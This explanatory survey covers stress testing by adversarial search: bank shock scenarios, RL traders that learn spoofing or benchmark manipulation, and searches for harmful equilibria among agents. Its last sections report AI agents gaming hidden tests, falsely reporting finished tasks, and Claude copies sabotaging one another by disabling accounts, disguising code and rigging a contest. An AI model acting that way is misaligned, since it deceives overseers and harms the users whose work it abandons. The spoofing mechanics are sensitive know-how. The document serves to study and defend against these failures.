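Calafiore and colleagues handle such jumps by giving each bank a variable that is 1 if it may pay other banks and 0 if it pays nothing. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it gives the exact unpaid debt for any one shock. They get a lower bound on the worst case by calculating the unpaid debt for many sampled shocks. They get an upper bound by fixing which banks pay, checking that this pattern is possible for every shock in the region, and finding the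 largest unpaid debt under it. Splitting the region and choosing a pattern for each part tightens the upper bound.

The table gives results for an artificial network of 25 banks and five assets, as a share of all debt between the banks. Shock sizes are relative to the largest ε at which every bank can still cover its outside debts.

| Shock size | Worst of 1,536 samples | Upper bound, whole region | Upper bound after splitting |
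|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 57.7% | 17.7% |

After splitting, the bounds agree to within rounding error, which proves that the worst sampled shock is the worst possible one in the model. On a network of 353 banks, the worst of just 42 sampled shocks also matched the upper bound at 1.5, 2 and 3 times the threshold, and computing the bound took at most 21 seconds. The worst shock was evidently easy to find in that case, and the main achievement was proving that no worse one existed.

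This is a stronger guarantee than any black-box search can give, but it applies to a simple model. With many more assets, there would be far more ways to split the region. Unless the analyst rescales the price changes, the size limit treats a given change as equally plausible in a safe bond and a volatile share. It also ignores correlations. The model leaves out bankruptcy costs, forced sales that push prices down further, and traders who profit by making a fall worse.

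### What supervisors use

Regulators prescribe the adverse scenarios in the main official stress tests in the United States and the European Union, according to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026). No supervisor appears to choose its official scenario by searching a range of plausible scenarios for the one that causes the largest loss. Supervisors have known of the idea since at least 2019, when Martin Summer of the Austrian central bank and Thomas Breuer presented *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests* at a European Banking Authority workshop.

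The closest official exercise is the European Central Bank's 2026 reverse stress test of 110 banks. According to Hurlin and colleagues, each bank must identify geopolitical events that could reduce its core capital by at least 300 basis points. This is a form of the mirror problem, but the banks look for the events themselves. The ECB did not intend the results to affect capital guidance directly, and it planned to publish overall conclusions in summer 2026.

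Hurlin and colleagues propose an algorithm for this exercise. It finds the most probable combination of geopolitical and economic shocks that pushes a bank's capital ratio below a limit, along with different combinations that are almost as likely. However, their formula sets the limit at 0.97 times the starting ratio, which is 14.55 percent for a bank that starts at 15 percent. A fall of 300 basis points would take that bank to 12 percent, so a bank using the formula as written would search for much milder shocks.

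Supervisors may keep common scenarios partly because they want to compare banks, and the worst shock is different for each bank. They could still use a search to check the common scenario, by comparing each bank's loss in that scenario with the worst loss the search finds at the same distance. A large gap, like the one for the franc loans, would mean that the common scenario is a poor test for that bank.

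## Training an adversarial trader in a market simulator

In the bank searches, the disturbance was a set of price moves or a distribution of them. In a market, the danger can also come from a trader who watches what others do and responds. The searcher then has to look for a strategy, a rule that picks an order for every situation the trader can see. Even a simple trader has too many possible strategies to test them all. One that checks seven yes-or-no conditions can face 128 situations, and with six possible actions in each, it has 6¹²⁸ strategies, a number with 100 digits. So searchers usually train the trader by reinforcement learning.

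Plausibility also has to be judged differently, because a bank can estimate how likely a price move is, but nobody has a nominal distribution of strategies. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone would want to use the strategy. Traders might use a profitable strategy for the money, but they would need another reason to use one that loses a lot.

### A simulated order book

An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest offer to buy (the best bid) is for 100 shares at $9.99 and the lowest offer to sell (the best ask) is for 100 at $10.01. A trader can buy 100 shares immediately at $10.01 each, but this removes that offer, so the next buyer pays more. If the trader instead offers to buy at $9.98, the order stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it.

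Waiting orders affect prices because some traders read the order book and bid higher when they see more buyers than sellers. Spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them, exploits these traders. A spoofer who owns shares places large buy orders just below the best bid, waits for others to raise their bids, sells to them and cancels the buy orders.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a trader would learn to spoof just by pursuing profit. The simulator, ABIDES, contained 500 traders who bid at random around a private estimate of the share's value, 500 who traded whenever the price differed from their estimate, and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. All followed fixed rules.

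The adversary observed up to seven conditions, such as whether it owned shares, had unfilled orders or could sell at its target profit. It could buy immediately, place a buy order below the current price, sell, cancel its orders, replace them or do nothing. Its reward was its profit in dollars minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. It trained for 10 simulated days before a 10-day test.

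With all six actions, the adversary earned up to $121,000 a day, compared with $405 for a version that could only buy, sell or wait. A detector that Byrd had trained on a scripted spoofer gave the adversary's behavior an average score of 0.76 out of 1, although the adversary was not explicitly rewarded for spoofing.

Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing during training. One version reduced the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the detector's score, and another made suspicious actions less likely. These traders earned about $20,000 and $22,000 a day, with detector scores of 0.07 and 0.04. Byrd concludes that they had learned to profit without spoofing.

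The other traders' losses make this less convincing. The ten order-book readers together lost more than $760,000 a day to either version, compared with $14,000 when the adversary could only buy, sell or wait (Byrd's averages per trader, multiplied by ten). The adversary may have learned a kind of manipulation that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that this method can prevent only behavior that the detector recognizes.

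### Profit, harm to one trader, or instability

The choice of reward determines which strategy the search treats as the worst. Byrd trained separate adversaries with different sizes of spoofing order:

| Order size | Adversary's daily profit | Order-book readers' combined daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | $24,000 | $1.0 million |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $2.6 million |
| 1,500 | $121,000 | $5.0 million |
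| 2,000 | $96,000 | $5.7 million |
| 2,500 | $62,000 | $7.0 million |

A search for profit would lead to orders of 1,500, while a search for harm to the order-book readers would lead to orders of 2,500. With orders of 2,500, the readers lost more than 100 times what the adversary gained, and most of what they lost went to other background traders. Profit is a good reward for finding what a greedy trader or a careless trading program might do, but it can miss strategies that do more damage and earn less.

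A firm can test its own trading software by rewarding the adversary for harming that software. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, did this in three simulated markets. Their adversary reduced a basic learning trader's profits by 139 percent, turning them into losses. It reduced profits by 94 percent for a group of models trading together and by 86 percent for an industrial partner's software. Spooner and Savani (2020) used an adversary to improve a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell, by training it against an opponent that chose market conditions to hurt it.

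A regulator is more interested in the stability of the whole market, but none of the studies described here trains a trader directly to destabilize it. Rewarding the adversary for any fall in price would teach us little, because a trader with unlimited money can cause one by selling enough shares. A more useful reward would be

$$R=F_{\text{with}}-F_{\text{without}}-c\,\max(0,\,L-B)$$

Here F is the largest percentage fall in price within five minutes, measured in two runs that use the same random numbers, one with the adversary and one without. L is the adversary's loss, B is its budget and c is a penalty for exceeding that budget. If the price falls by 2 percent without the adversary and 7 percent with it, an adversary that stays within its budget scores 5. The regulator could then lower the budget to find out how cheaply someone could cause such a fall.

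### Losing money in the market to gain outside it

A trader can also profit by losing money in the market, if its trades move a benchmark. A benchmark is a published figure, such as an average price or an interest rate, that determines payments under other contracts. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with one manipulator and ten background traders. The benchmark was the average price of all trades, and the manipulator's total profit was

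$$V=V_{\text{market}}+\psi\beta$$

where β is the benchmark and ψ is the manipulator's stake in it, either 40 or −40. With a stake of 40, raising the benchmark by 100 earns 4,000, so manipulation pays if it costs less than that in the market.

The manipulator could shift its prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 on a security worth about 100,000. The background traders could choose among five simple strategies. In three markets with different levels of volatility and information, Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no trader gains by changing only its own strategy. Each market had an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500.

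Manipulation reduced the manipulator's trading profit but increased its total profit. The background traders also gained as a group, because the manipulator traded with them at prices unfavorable to itself. The losers were outsiders whose contracts gained value when the benchmark moved the other way. A searcher who measures only the losses of traders in the market would therefore miss the victims. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added a manipulator trained by deep reinforcement learning in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* and reported the same pattern.

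### Manipulation through curved price impact

A newer study, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), uses a market simple enough to calculate which strategies are profitable. A formula for price impact, the effect of an order on the price, replaces the other traders. Write v for the amount bought at each step, negative for a sale, and S for the market price. Then

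$$S_t=S_{t-1}+f(v_t)+\sigma\xi_t,\qquad f(v)=\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$$

$$\tilde S_t=S_{t-1}+\kappa v_t$$

An order permanently moves the market price by f(v), and σξ adds random noise. The trader deals at the second price, S̃, which gets worse as the order gets larger. The experiments use δ = 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the market price only 1.26 times as far.

The trader must make a round trip, starting and ending with no holdings over 21 steps. It therefore can't profit by simply holding a security that happens to rise. Its expected profit is

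$$E[X]=-\sum_t f(v_t)\sum_{j>t}v_j-\kappa\sum_t v_t^2$$

If impact were linear, f(v) = θv, this would simplify to (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared orders. With the study's values, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, every round trip would lose money on average. With curved impact, twenty small purchases each raise the price, but selling the whole amount in one order lowers it only about 1.35 times as much as one purchase raised it. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and sell near the top in a few larger orders.

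According to the paper's formula, the most profitable strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed is to buy about 0.18 units at each of the first 18 steps and sell over the last three, for an expected profit of about 0.0010. Buying ten times as fast would lose money, because the cost of trading rises with the square of the order size while the benefit rises more slowly.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways to find such a strategy from limited data. The model-based method used the known form of the equations, but estimated θ, κ and δ from simulated orders before calculating a strategy. The learner, which used a reinforcement-learning method called DDPG, received only its holdings, the time and the price as inputs, and trained on 500 runs. The table gives average profit in 1,000 new simulations, in units of 0.0001. The model-based figures are averaged over 100 repeats of the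 whole procedure.

| Volatility | Learner, 500 runs | Model, 500 orders | Model, 5,000 orders | Two speeds, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.003 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |

At intermediate volatility, the learner beat the model-based method even when that method had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the learner lost to the model fitted on 5,000 orders but beat the one fitted on 500. At high volatility, no method produced a statistically significant profit.

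Manipulation could still be profitable despite that last result, because volatility does not appear in the formula for expected profit. A given strategy earns the same on average at every volatility level, but higher volatility makes the profit harder to detect. At the highest level, even the two-speed strategy would need about 74,000 tests for an even chance of a significant result. That level is also the most realistic of the three, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft shares. A trader in such a market would have great difficulty learning the strategy from experience.

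Another problem is that the printed formula for the learner's reward counts purchases as income and sales as costs, the opposite of the real cash flow. Tsaknaki and colleagues report that reversing the reward's sign makes the learner sell first and buy later. Either order can be profitable because the model treats buying and selling symmetrically. But if the program used the printed formula, the learner was not trained to maximize the profit measured in the test, and the study would be weaker evidence that profit-seeking algorithms discover manipulation.

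### Scripted, searched and language-model traders

Some manipulators also have to avoid detection. In 2020, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a generator that disguised spoofing as market making, together with a detector trained to identify the disguised spoofing. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of traders and controls in a simulated market. The controls are gates, which can reject an order before it reaches the book, and detectors, which check for suspicious patterns afterwards.

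The language models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 received ordinary tasks, either buying a fixed amount or making a market, in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes. The only alerts came from market-making sessions in which a model traded with itself. Without a gate, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when given a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The gates eliminated these alerts by rejecting such orders, but also reduced Sonnet's completed trades by about 15 percent. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design a manipulative strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds. They tried only one wording and one model, so the refusals don't show what other language models would do.

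A fixed script placed six waiting orders, traded on the other side and then canceled what remained. It triggered an alert on all 100 test paths. A random search over similar strategies, with a penalty for alerts, found one that kept about 81 percent of the script's gain without triggering any. Reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over random search when each had 80 trials.

"Gain" here is the trader's final wealth minus its wealth in a matching run where prices don't respond to waiting orders. This is different from profit, and the searched strategies generally lost money overall because they paid the difference between the buying and selling price on their trades. A legitimate market maker in the same simulator gained more from the price response than any of them, so gain alone can't show that a strategy is manipulative.

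Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector on strategies from the same family. It caught all 2,400 test sessions with searched strategies, but it wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large legitimate market maker. Because the training and test strategies were so similar, the 100% detection rate is weak evidence of how the detector would do against a different kind of manipulation.

### Real weaknesses and simulator artifacts

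An adversary that wins in a simulator may be exploiting the market's rules, or it may only be exploiting background traders that never learn. A real firm that kept losing money would change its program or leave the market. In Byrd's simulated market with the largest spoofing orders, nine of the ten traders that read the order book lost an average of $757,000 a day each and kept trading. Those nine lost about $1,800 a day each even when the adversary could only buy, sell or wait.

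The searcher can test for this by fixing the adversary's strategy and letting its victims retrain or quit. If the profit disappears, the weakness lasts only as long as the victims take to adapt. That can still matter, because five days of losses at $7 million a day come to $35 million. The searcher should then retrain the adversary against the adapted traders, since it may find another strategy. Whether spoofing survives when all traders adapt depends on the market's equilibria. *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (Ardon, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator in which the traders who offer prices and those who accept them learn at the same time.

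Unusually high rewards also need checking. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021) trained a trader to complete a large order cheaply, and traced spikes in its reward to rare, unrealistic behavior in the simulated market. Replaying the trades from a spike can show whether the reward came from a realistic market reaction or from a fault in the simulation, such as an order book with no offers left.

Nandi and colleagues also tested their assumption that larger waiting orders move prices further. They used ABIDES, a market simulator in which prices move only because other traders react. Small orders near the best price had about the effect they had assumed for two of their stocks, but orders six times as large moved the price no further. Their main simulator therefore probably exaggerates the gains from very large orders.

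They also replayed the searched strategies on real price paths. With two of the price responses, the strategies kept most of their gain but triggered alerts in 16 or 17 of 30 periods, compared with none on simulated paths. Their ability to avoid detection had depended on the simulator's unusually calm prices. A new search on the real paths reduced the alerts to three or four periods. With one response the gain stayed about the same, and with the other it fell by about 70 percent.

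Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, derives conditions under which a learning algorithm will spoof in a simple model of the order book, and finds that Nasdaq data satisfy them. This suggests that the incentive to manipulate also exists outside the simulator, which makes it less likely that Byrd's result is only an artifact of ten badly designed traders. However, Cartea's result also relies on a model, and it is not evidence that any algorithm has spoofed on Nasdaq.

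## Finding harmful equilibria among many agents

The traders that lost money to Byrd's spoofer never changed their strategies, so that simulation can't show how long the losses would last. Duration matters because a small daily loss can eventually add up to more than a large one that soon stops. If a trick costs other traders $1 million a day but stops working after ten days because they adapt, they lose $10 million. A trick that costs them $100,000 a day and still works after they adapt costs $25 million every year, assuming 250 trading days.

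Equilibrium is the natural test of whether a failure will last. If one trader can earn more by switching strategies while the others carry on as before, someone will probably switch eventually, and the failure may disappear. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching alone, so the failure can continue until traders change together or a regulator changes the rules. The test is imperfect because traders may take years to notice a better strategy, and some groups never settle, since every change gives someone else a reason to change.

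### Four traders who hold or sell

Suppose four traders each choose to hold or sell. Holding pays 10 minus 4 for each other trader who sells, and selling pays 6 minus 1 for each other trader who sells. The regret of an outcome is the most that any one trader could gain by switching alone. For a set of strategies σ, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\max_i\left[\max_{s}\,u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\right]$$

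where u is the payoff to trader i, s is any strategy that trader could use, and σ with the subscript −i is what the others do. An equilibrium has zero regret.

| Sellers | Each holder gets | Each seller gets | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | – | 3 | 12 | 0 |

It is an equilibrium for everyone to hold, and also for everyone to sell. An ordinary worst-case search would return the outcome with three sellers, which has the lowest total, 10. That outcome is unlikely to last, because the remaining holder can gain 5 by selling too. The worst outcome that can last is everyone selling, with a total of 12.

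If each of the other three sells with probability q, holding pays 10 − 12q on average and selling pays 6 − 3q. Selling is better once q is above 4/9. At exactly 4/9 the two pay the same, which gives a third equilibrium, but a slight increase in q makes selling the better choice for everyone.

Suppose a search starts with all four traders holding and then simulates one of them selling. The seller's payoff falls from 10 to 6, so the search confirms an equilibrium after two simulations. If it stops there, it reports a total payoff of 40 and never simulates two sellers. A search that starts with each trader equally likely to hold or sell ends with all four selling, because the starting probability of selling, 1/2, is more than 4/9.

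### Estimating the game from simulations

In a realistic market, nobody has a table of payoffs like this one. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates the table with a simulator. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of work on the method, which has these steps:

1. Choose a few strategies for each participant.
2. Simulate combinations of them many times.
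3. Average the results to estimate what each participant earns in each combination.
4. Find the equilibria of the resulting game.
5. Look for a strategy outside the chosen set that would earn someone more.
6. If there is one, add it and repeat from step 2.

The survey's running example is an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the next good would add to its winnings. In 10,000 simulations of each combination, the only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is for all three to bid 30 percent, which earns each of them 51.5. If one bidder switches to 50 percent while the others stay at 30, it earns 44.2.

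If all three bidders bid 50 percent, each earns 36.8. This isn't an exact equilibrium, because a bidder that alone drops to 30 percent earns 36.9. But the regret is only about 0.1, so no bidder has much reason to change its bid, even though each earns 29 percent less than if all bid 30 percent. A search for lasting failures should therefore include outcomes with low regret as well as exact equilibria.

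Sampling error is another reason to keep approximate equilibria. If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, every true equilibrium among the chosen strategies has an estimated regret of at most 2ε. Keeping all outcomes up to that limit prevents the search from discarding a harmful equilibrium, but it also keeps some that aren't real. In a test on 100 random auctions, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria with 100 samples per combination and fewer as they increased the number to 1,000.

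### Training new strategies

An engineer who writes every strategy by hand may miss an important one. Policy-space response oracles, a method DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, generate strategies with reinforcement learning. Each round starts with a game built from the strategies found so far. The algorithm chooses a mixture of those strategies as a target and trains a new strategy for each participant to do as well as possible against the others' part of the mixture. It then adds the new strategies, simulates the new combinations and solves the larger game. This method trains every participant, whereas Byrd trained only the manipulator.

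If the target is always the current equilibrium, the algorithm stops when training produces nothing better than the strategies it already has. This rule can miss a harmful equilibrium. In the four-trader game, a search that starts with holding as its only strategy trains against three holders, finds that holding is the best reply, and stops without ever adding selling.

Regret can also rise as the search proceeds. Wellman and colleagues warn of this with a small game in which adding four strategies one at a time gives regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. A search stopped after three strategies would give a less stable answer than one stopped after the first. There are many rules for choosing the target, but nobody knows which works best for a given game.

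The measured regret also depends on how well the training works. If reinforcement learning misses a profitable switch, the search will report an equilibrium where there isn't one.

### The cost of many players

Twenty players with five strategies each can make 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, choices. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves

$$\binom{20+5-1}{20}=10{,}626$$

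combinations. At 20,000 runs per combination and one second per run, simulating all of them would take 6.7 years. With four players there are 70 combinations, which would take 16 days. Researchers therefore often approximate a large game with a smaller one whose payoffs come from simulations of the full game.

Hierarchical reduction replaces the twenty-player game with a four-player game in which each player controls five of the original players. This can remove the harmful equilibrium a searcher is looking for. Suppose all twenty traders are selling, and holding pays more than selling only if at least five of them hold. No trader can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But in the reduced game, a single player can switch five traders at once and gain, so the equilibrium disappears.

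Deviation-preserving reduction avoids this error. It calculates a player's payoff from a simulation in which that player represents one trader and the other 19 traders are divided evenly among the strategies of the other three reduced players. This preserves every equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. The method needs more simulations because each player's payoff requires its own. With five possible strategies for that player and 35 combinations for the other three, the reduced game needs 175 combinations from the full game instead of 70. Because 19 isn't divisible by three, a searcher also has to round or simulate 19 or 22 traders instead of 20.

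Both reductions assume that players are interchangeable and that payoffs change gradually with the number using each strategy. If 28 traders are reduced to four, the simulations include only cases where 0, 1, 9, 10, 18, 19, 27 or 28 of them use a given strategy, so they would miss a crash that happens only when five traders sell. Wellman and colleagues warn that the error can be arbitrarily large, although a 2018 study of financial markets with up to 216 traders found it small compared with the payoffs' normal variation.

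Checking a suspected equilibrium in the full game takes much less work than finding it there. If all twenty players use the same strategy, the check covers five combinations, one where everyone uses that strategy and one for each of the four alternatives a single player could switch to.

### Spoofing after traders adapt

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, used this method to test whether traders would stop reading the order book if someone was spoofing. They simulated markets with 28 or 65 ordinary traders under nine combinations of price volatility and information quality. Each trader could choose from seven strategies that ignored the order book and four that used it to predict which prices others would accept. With 28 traders, that makes about 473 million strategy combinations. Deviation-preserving reduction to four players cut this to 3,146, and the search needed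 only some of them. The reduction treats one trader individually and splits the rest into equal groups, which is possible here because 27 divides by three and 64 by four. They simulated each combination they tested 20,000 times.

Without a spoofer, some traders read the order book in equilibrium in most of the markets. The exceptions were two of the nine markets with 28 traders, where prices were volatile and traders' own information was fairly good.

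The spoofer then kept a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid, in order books that normally held about 12 or 30 units on each side. Prices rose in every market with order-book readers. These readers lost more than the other traders gained. When readers outnumbered other traders, the effect grew over time, because each reader's higher bids seemed to confirm what the other readers believed.

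Spoofing added little profit. In the smaller market, a trader that bought low, spoofed and then sold made an average of 206.1, about 2 percent more than the 201.8 it made if it waited instead of spoofing. In the larger market, it made 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without, a difference of about 9 percent. Most of the profit came from prices returning to their average.

Wang and Wellman then let the ordinary traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present. Fewer read the order book, but some still did in most markets. Where they did, their combined gains were generally lower than without spoofing, although the effect was unclear in the larger market when traders' own information was very poor. Order-book readers remained in equilibrium because the information was still useful enough to outweigh the harm from being misled. This is better evidence of a lasting weakness than Byrd's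 result, because these traders could change strategies.

However, the spoofer followed a fixed rule and couldn't choose to stop. The study therefore shows that markets can stay vulnerable after ordinary traders adapt, but not that spoofing would remain profitable enough for anyone to continue. A stricter test would let the spoofer choose its strategy too, including honest trading. The spoofer could also react instantly, so its fake buy orders were never filled. Wang and Wellman consider the limited choice of strategies the most important weakness of their analysis.

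The same approach can test remedies. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, proposed hiding the best few prices on each side of the book, which makes it harder for a spoofer to place misleading orders safely. They found that trying to uncover the hidden prices brought the spoofer more cost and risk than gain. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in highly liquid markets, where traders can buy and sell easily.

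### Searching for the worst equilibrium directly

These studies look for equilibria and then measure the harm. A more direct search would look for the outcome that does the most harm among those with regret below some limit. One way to set this up is to minimize

$$\text{total payoff}+c\times\text{regret}$$

where c is the penalty for instability. With three sellers in the four-trader game, this comes to 10 + 5c, and with all selling it is 12. If c is below 0.4, the search returns three sellers, which isn't an equilibrium. If it is higher, the search correctly returns all selling.

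In a small game, the searcher can calculate regret for every combination of choices. In a large one, this takes a lot of computation because each calculation requires its own search over everything each participant could do instead. Participants may also randomize, so a list of fixed choices doesn't cover every equilibrium.

Changing the training objective may be more practical. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2024 method that steers a search towards equilibria with chosen qualities by training new strategies to maximize something other than their own payoff. A safety tester could use it to look for harmful equilibria. Suppose the four-trader search again starts with everyone holding, but now rewards a new strategy for its own payoff minus the payoffs of the other three. Holding scores 10 − 30 = −20 and selling scores 6 − 18 = −12, so the search adds selling. It must then solve the game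 with the real payoffs, which shows that everyone selling is an equilibrium. Without this step, the search would show only that a malicious trader can hurt others. The method can still miss a harmful equilibrium if it depends on a strategy that the new objective doesn't favor either.

The number of possible strategies is a bigger obstacle with language models, because a strategy can be any way of turning a conversation into text. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem manageable by letting each model choose only how much weight to give the opinions of different groups of people. In the paper's example, language models run social media accounts and try to attract a large audience, be consistent and avoid copying one another. At equilibrium, there can be groups whose opinions every account ignores.

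In a simplified version, five accounts each choose to serve one of two groups, which make up 90 and 10 percent of the audience. An account earns its group's share of the audience, minus 0.1 for every other account serving the same group. If all five serve the larger group, each earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Switching to the smaller group would earn only 0.1, so nobody switches and the smaller group goes unserved. If the platform raises the penalty to 0.3, each account earns 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 when all five serve the larger group, so an account would do better by switching and earning 0.1. A platform could therefore remove this harmful equilibrium by changing its ranking rules. The calculation relies on an assumed formula for what the accounts want, so it is a reason to look for this failure in real systems, not evidence that it happens there.

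### Which equilibrium would occur

The traders may not end up all selling, even though that is an equilibrium. To estimate how likely each equilibrium is, one can start from many random mixtures of strategies, let the more successful strategies spread, and count how often each equilibrium results. If every initial probability of selling is equally likely, 44 percent of starts lead to all holding and 56 percent to all selling. But these percentages are a poor estimate for a real market, where most traders may already be holding.

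Another approach adds occasional random mistakes and measures what share of its time the group spends at each outcome over the long run. This gives a single probability distribution over outcomes, but it may not favor one equilibrium. In the four-trader game, for example, leaving either equilibrium takes two mistakes.

A more useful question for a supervisor is what would push the market from the good equilibrium to the bad one. Suppose lenders force one trader to sell. The other three still earn more by holding (6) than by selling (5). If lenders force two to sell, the remaining two earn 2 by holding and 4 by selling, so they sell as well. Even after the lenders stop, a trader who goes back to holding alone earns −2 instead of the 3 from selling. The supervisor can therefore treat forced sales as the disturbance and search for the smallest number of them that tips the market, which is two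 in this example.

### Whether language-model agents reach equilibria

All of this is less useful for groups of language models if they don't respond to incentives the way game theory assumes. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reviews experiments in which some models reach an equilibrium, but many follow crude rules of thumb or change their behavior when researchers slightly reword the instructions.

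Kang then proves that agents will eventually play close to an equilibrium if they keep inferring the others' strategies from past play and respond well to what they infer. The proof applies to infinitely repeated games in which agents see every past action and start with beliefs that don't rule out the others' true strategies. It excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. Kang reports that simulations of five games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, agree with the theory. But the agent that best fit the theory used an added procedure to guess the opponent's strategy and evaluate plans against it, and each agent played a copy of itself. A market of different models with ordinary prompts may behave differently. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be a good one, and it allows an outcome in which four traders all end up selling.

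Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that could read each other's code before playing. On a test with 239 programs whose names were hidden, the best model predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner, so understanding code was not the main obstacle. They report that populations of such agents converge to approximate equilibria. However, they started the populations with only three kinds of goal (cooperative, deceptive and purely self-interested), and a program outside those populations might still have done better.

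Training can make models harder to exploit, but the evidence that it leads to equilibrium is weak. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, point out that a cartel can be stable and still harm everyone outside it. Their method therefore penalizes collusion and harm to outsiders as well as vulnerability to exploitation. In a simplified form of poker, none of the test opponents gained an advantage over the trained models, but other opponents might have. Their description of the method is also inconsistent. The printed algorithm subtracts the same penalty from every run in a group, which they say can cancel out during training, but elsewhere they say the penalty differs between runs.

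Engineers can measure regret in observed behavior instead of assuming that language models reach equilibrium. For example, if four language-model traders all end up selling, an engineer can replace one with a program that holds and rerun the simulation. If the program earns less than the model it replaced, and other alternatives do no better, the failure is likely to last. If it earns more, the failure can still last until a model finds the better strategy, so the engineer should run the original group longer to see whether one does.

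## Searching for failures in groups of language-model agents

Replacing one trader with a program tests an existing group, but a searcher can also change the group itself. The disturbances can include the agents' instructions and goals, the models that run them, the number of agents, which of them can exchange messages, the resources they share, and which of them are hostile. Suppose a group has six agents with different jobs, and each can run on one of three models. That allows 3⁶ = 729 combinations of models. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to choose which pairs can exchange messages. Together, these two choices give almost 24 million possible groups, even if the instructions stay the same.

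### Scoring a group

A search also needs a score for each run. One option is a program that checks the outcome, such as whether money left an account or whether software still passes its tests. Such a check is precise, but it covers only what its author thought of. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes an agent that needed a newer version of a shared library to print numbers in German format. It couldn't get the new version, so it rearranged the punctuation in the old version's output, and the result passed the hidden tests. Such workarounds occurred in only 12 of 4,000 tasks, but a search that rewarded passing the tests would tend to find more of them.

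The other option is to have a language model judge the record of messages and actions. A judge can notice a harmful plan that no check covers, but what agents write can mislead it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents by hand. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. A judge can also be misled when agents discuss a harmful plan but don't carry it out.

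*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores for collusion with those of three people on 36 transcripts. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 on whether collusion had occurred, but only 0.37 on attempts to tamper with other agents' decisions and 0.42 on deception. The people also disagreed with one another more on the last two questions.

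A judge's errors matter more in a search. If a judge wrongly reports a failure in 5 percent of safe runs, a search that tries 20 safe variations has a 64 percent chance of returning at least one false failure. It is therefore better to use the judge to guide the search, then confirm the result by checking the state of the system.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several group failures among the company's own Claude models. In one experiment, three copies of the same model each had to convert a shared Python program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic made 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

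Copies of every model began to treat one another as deliberately obstructive and to sabotage each other's work. They disabled accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy locking the others out or never reached a settlement.

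"Truce" is a lenient score for some of these runs. In some runs with Mythos models, one copy first locked the others out, then restored their access. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favored Rust, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. A search that scored only how a run ended would count such runs as safe.

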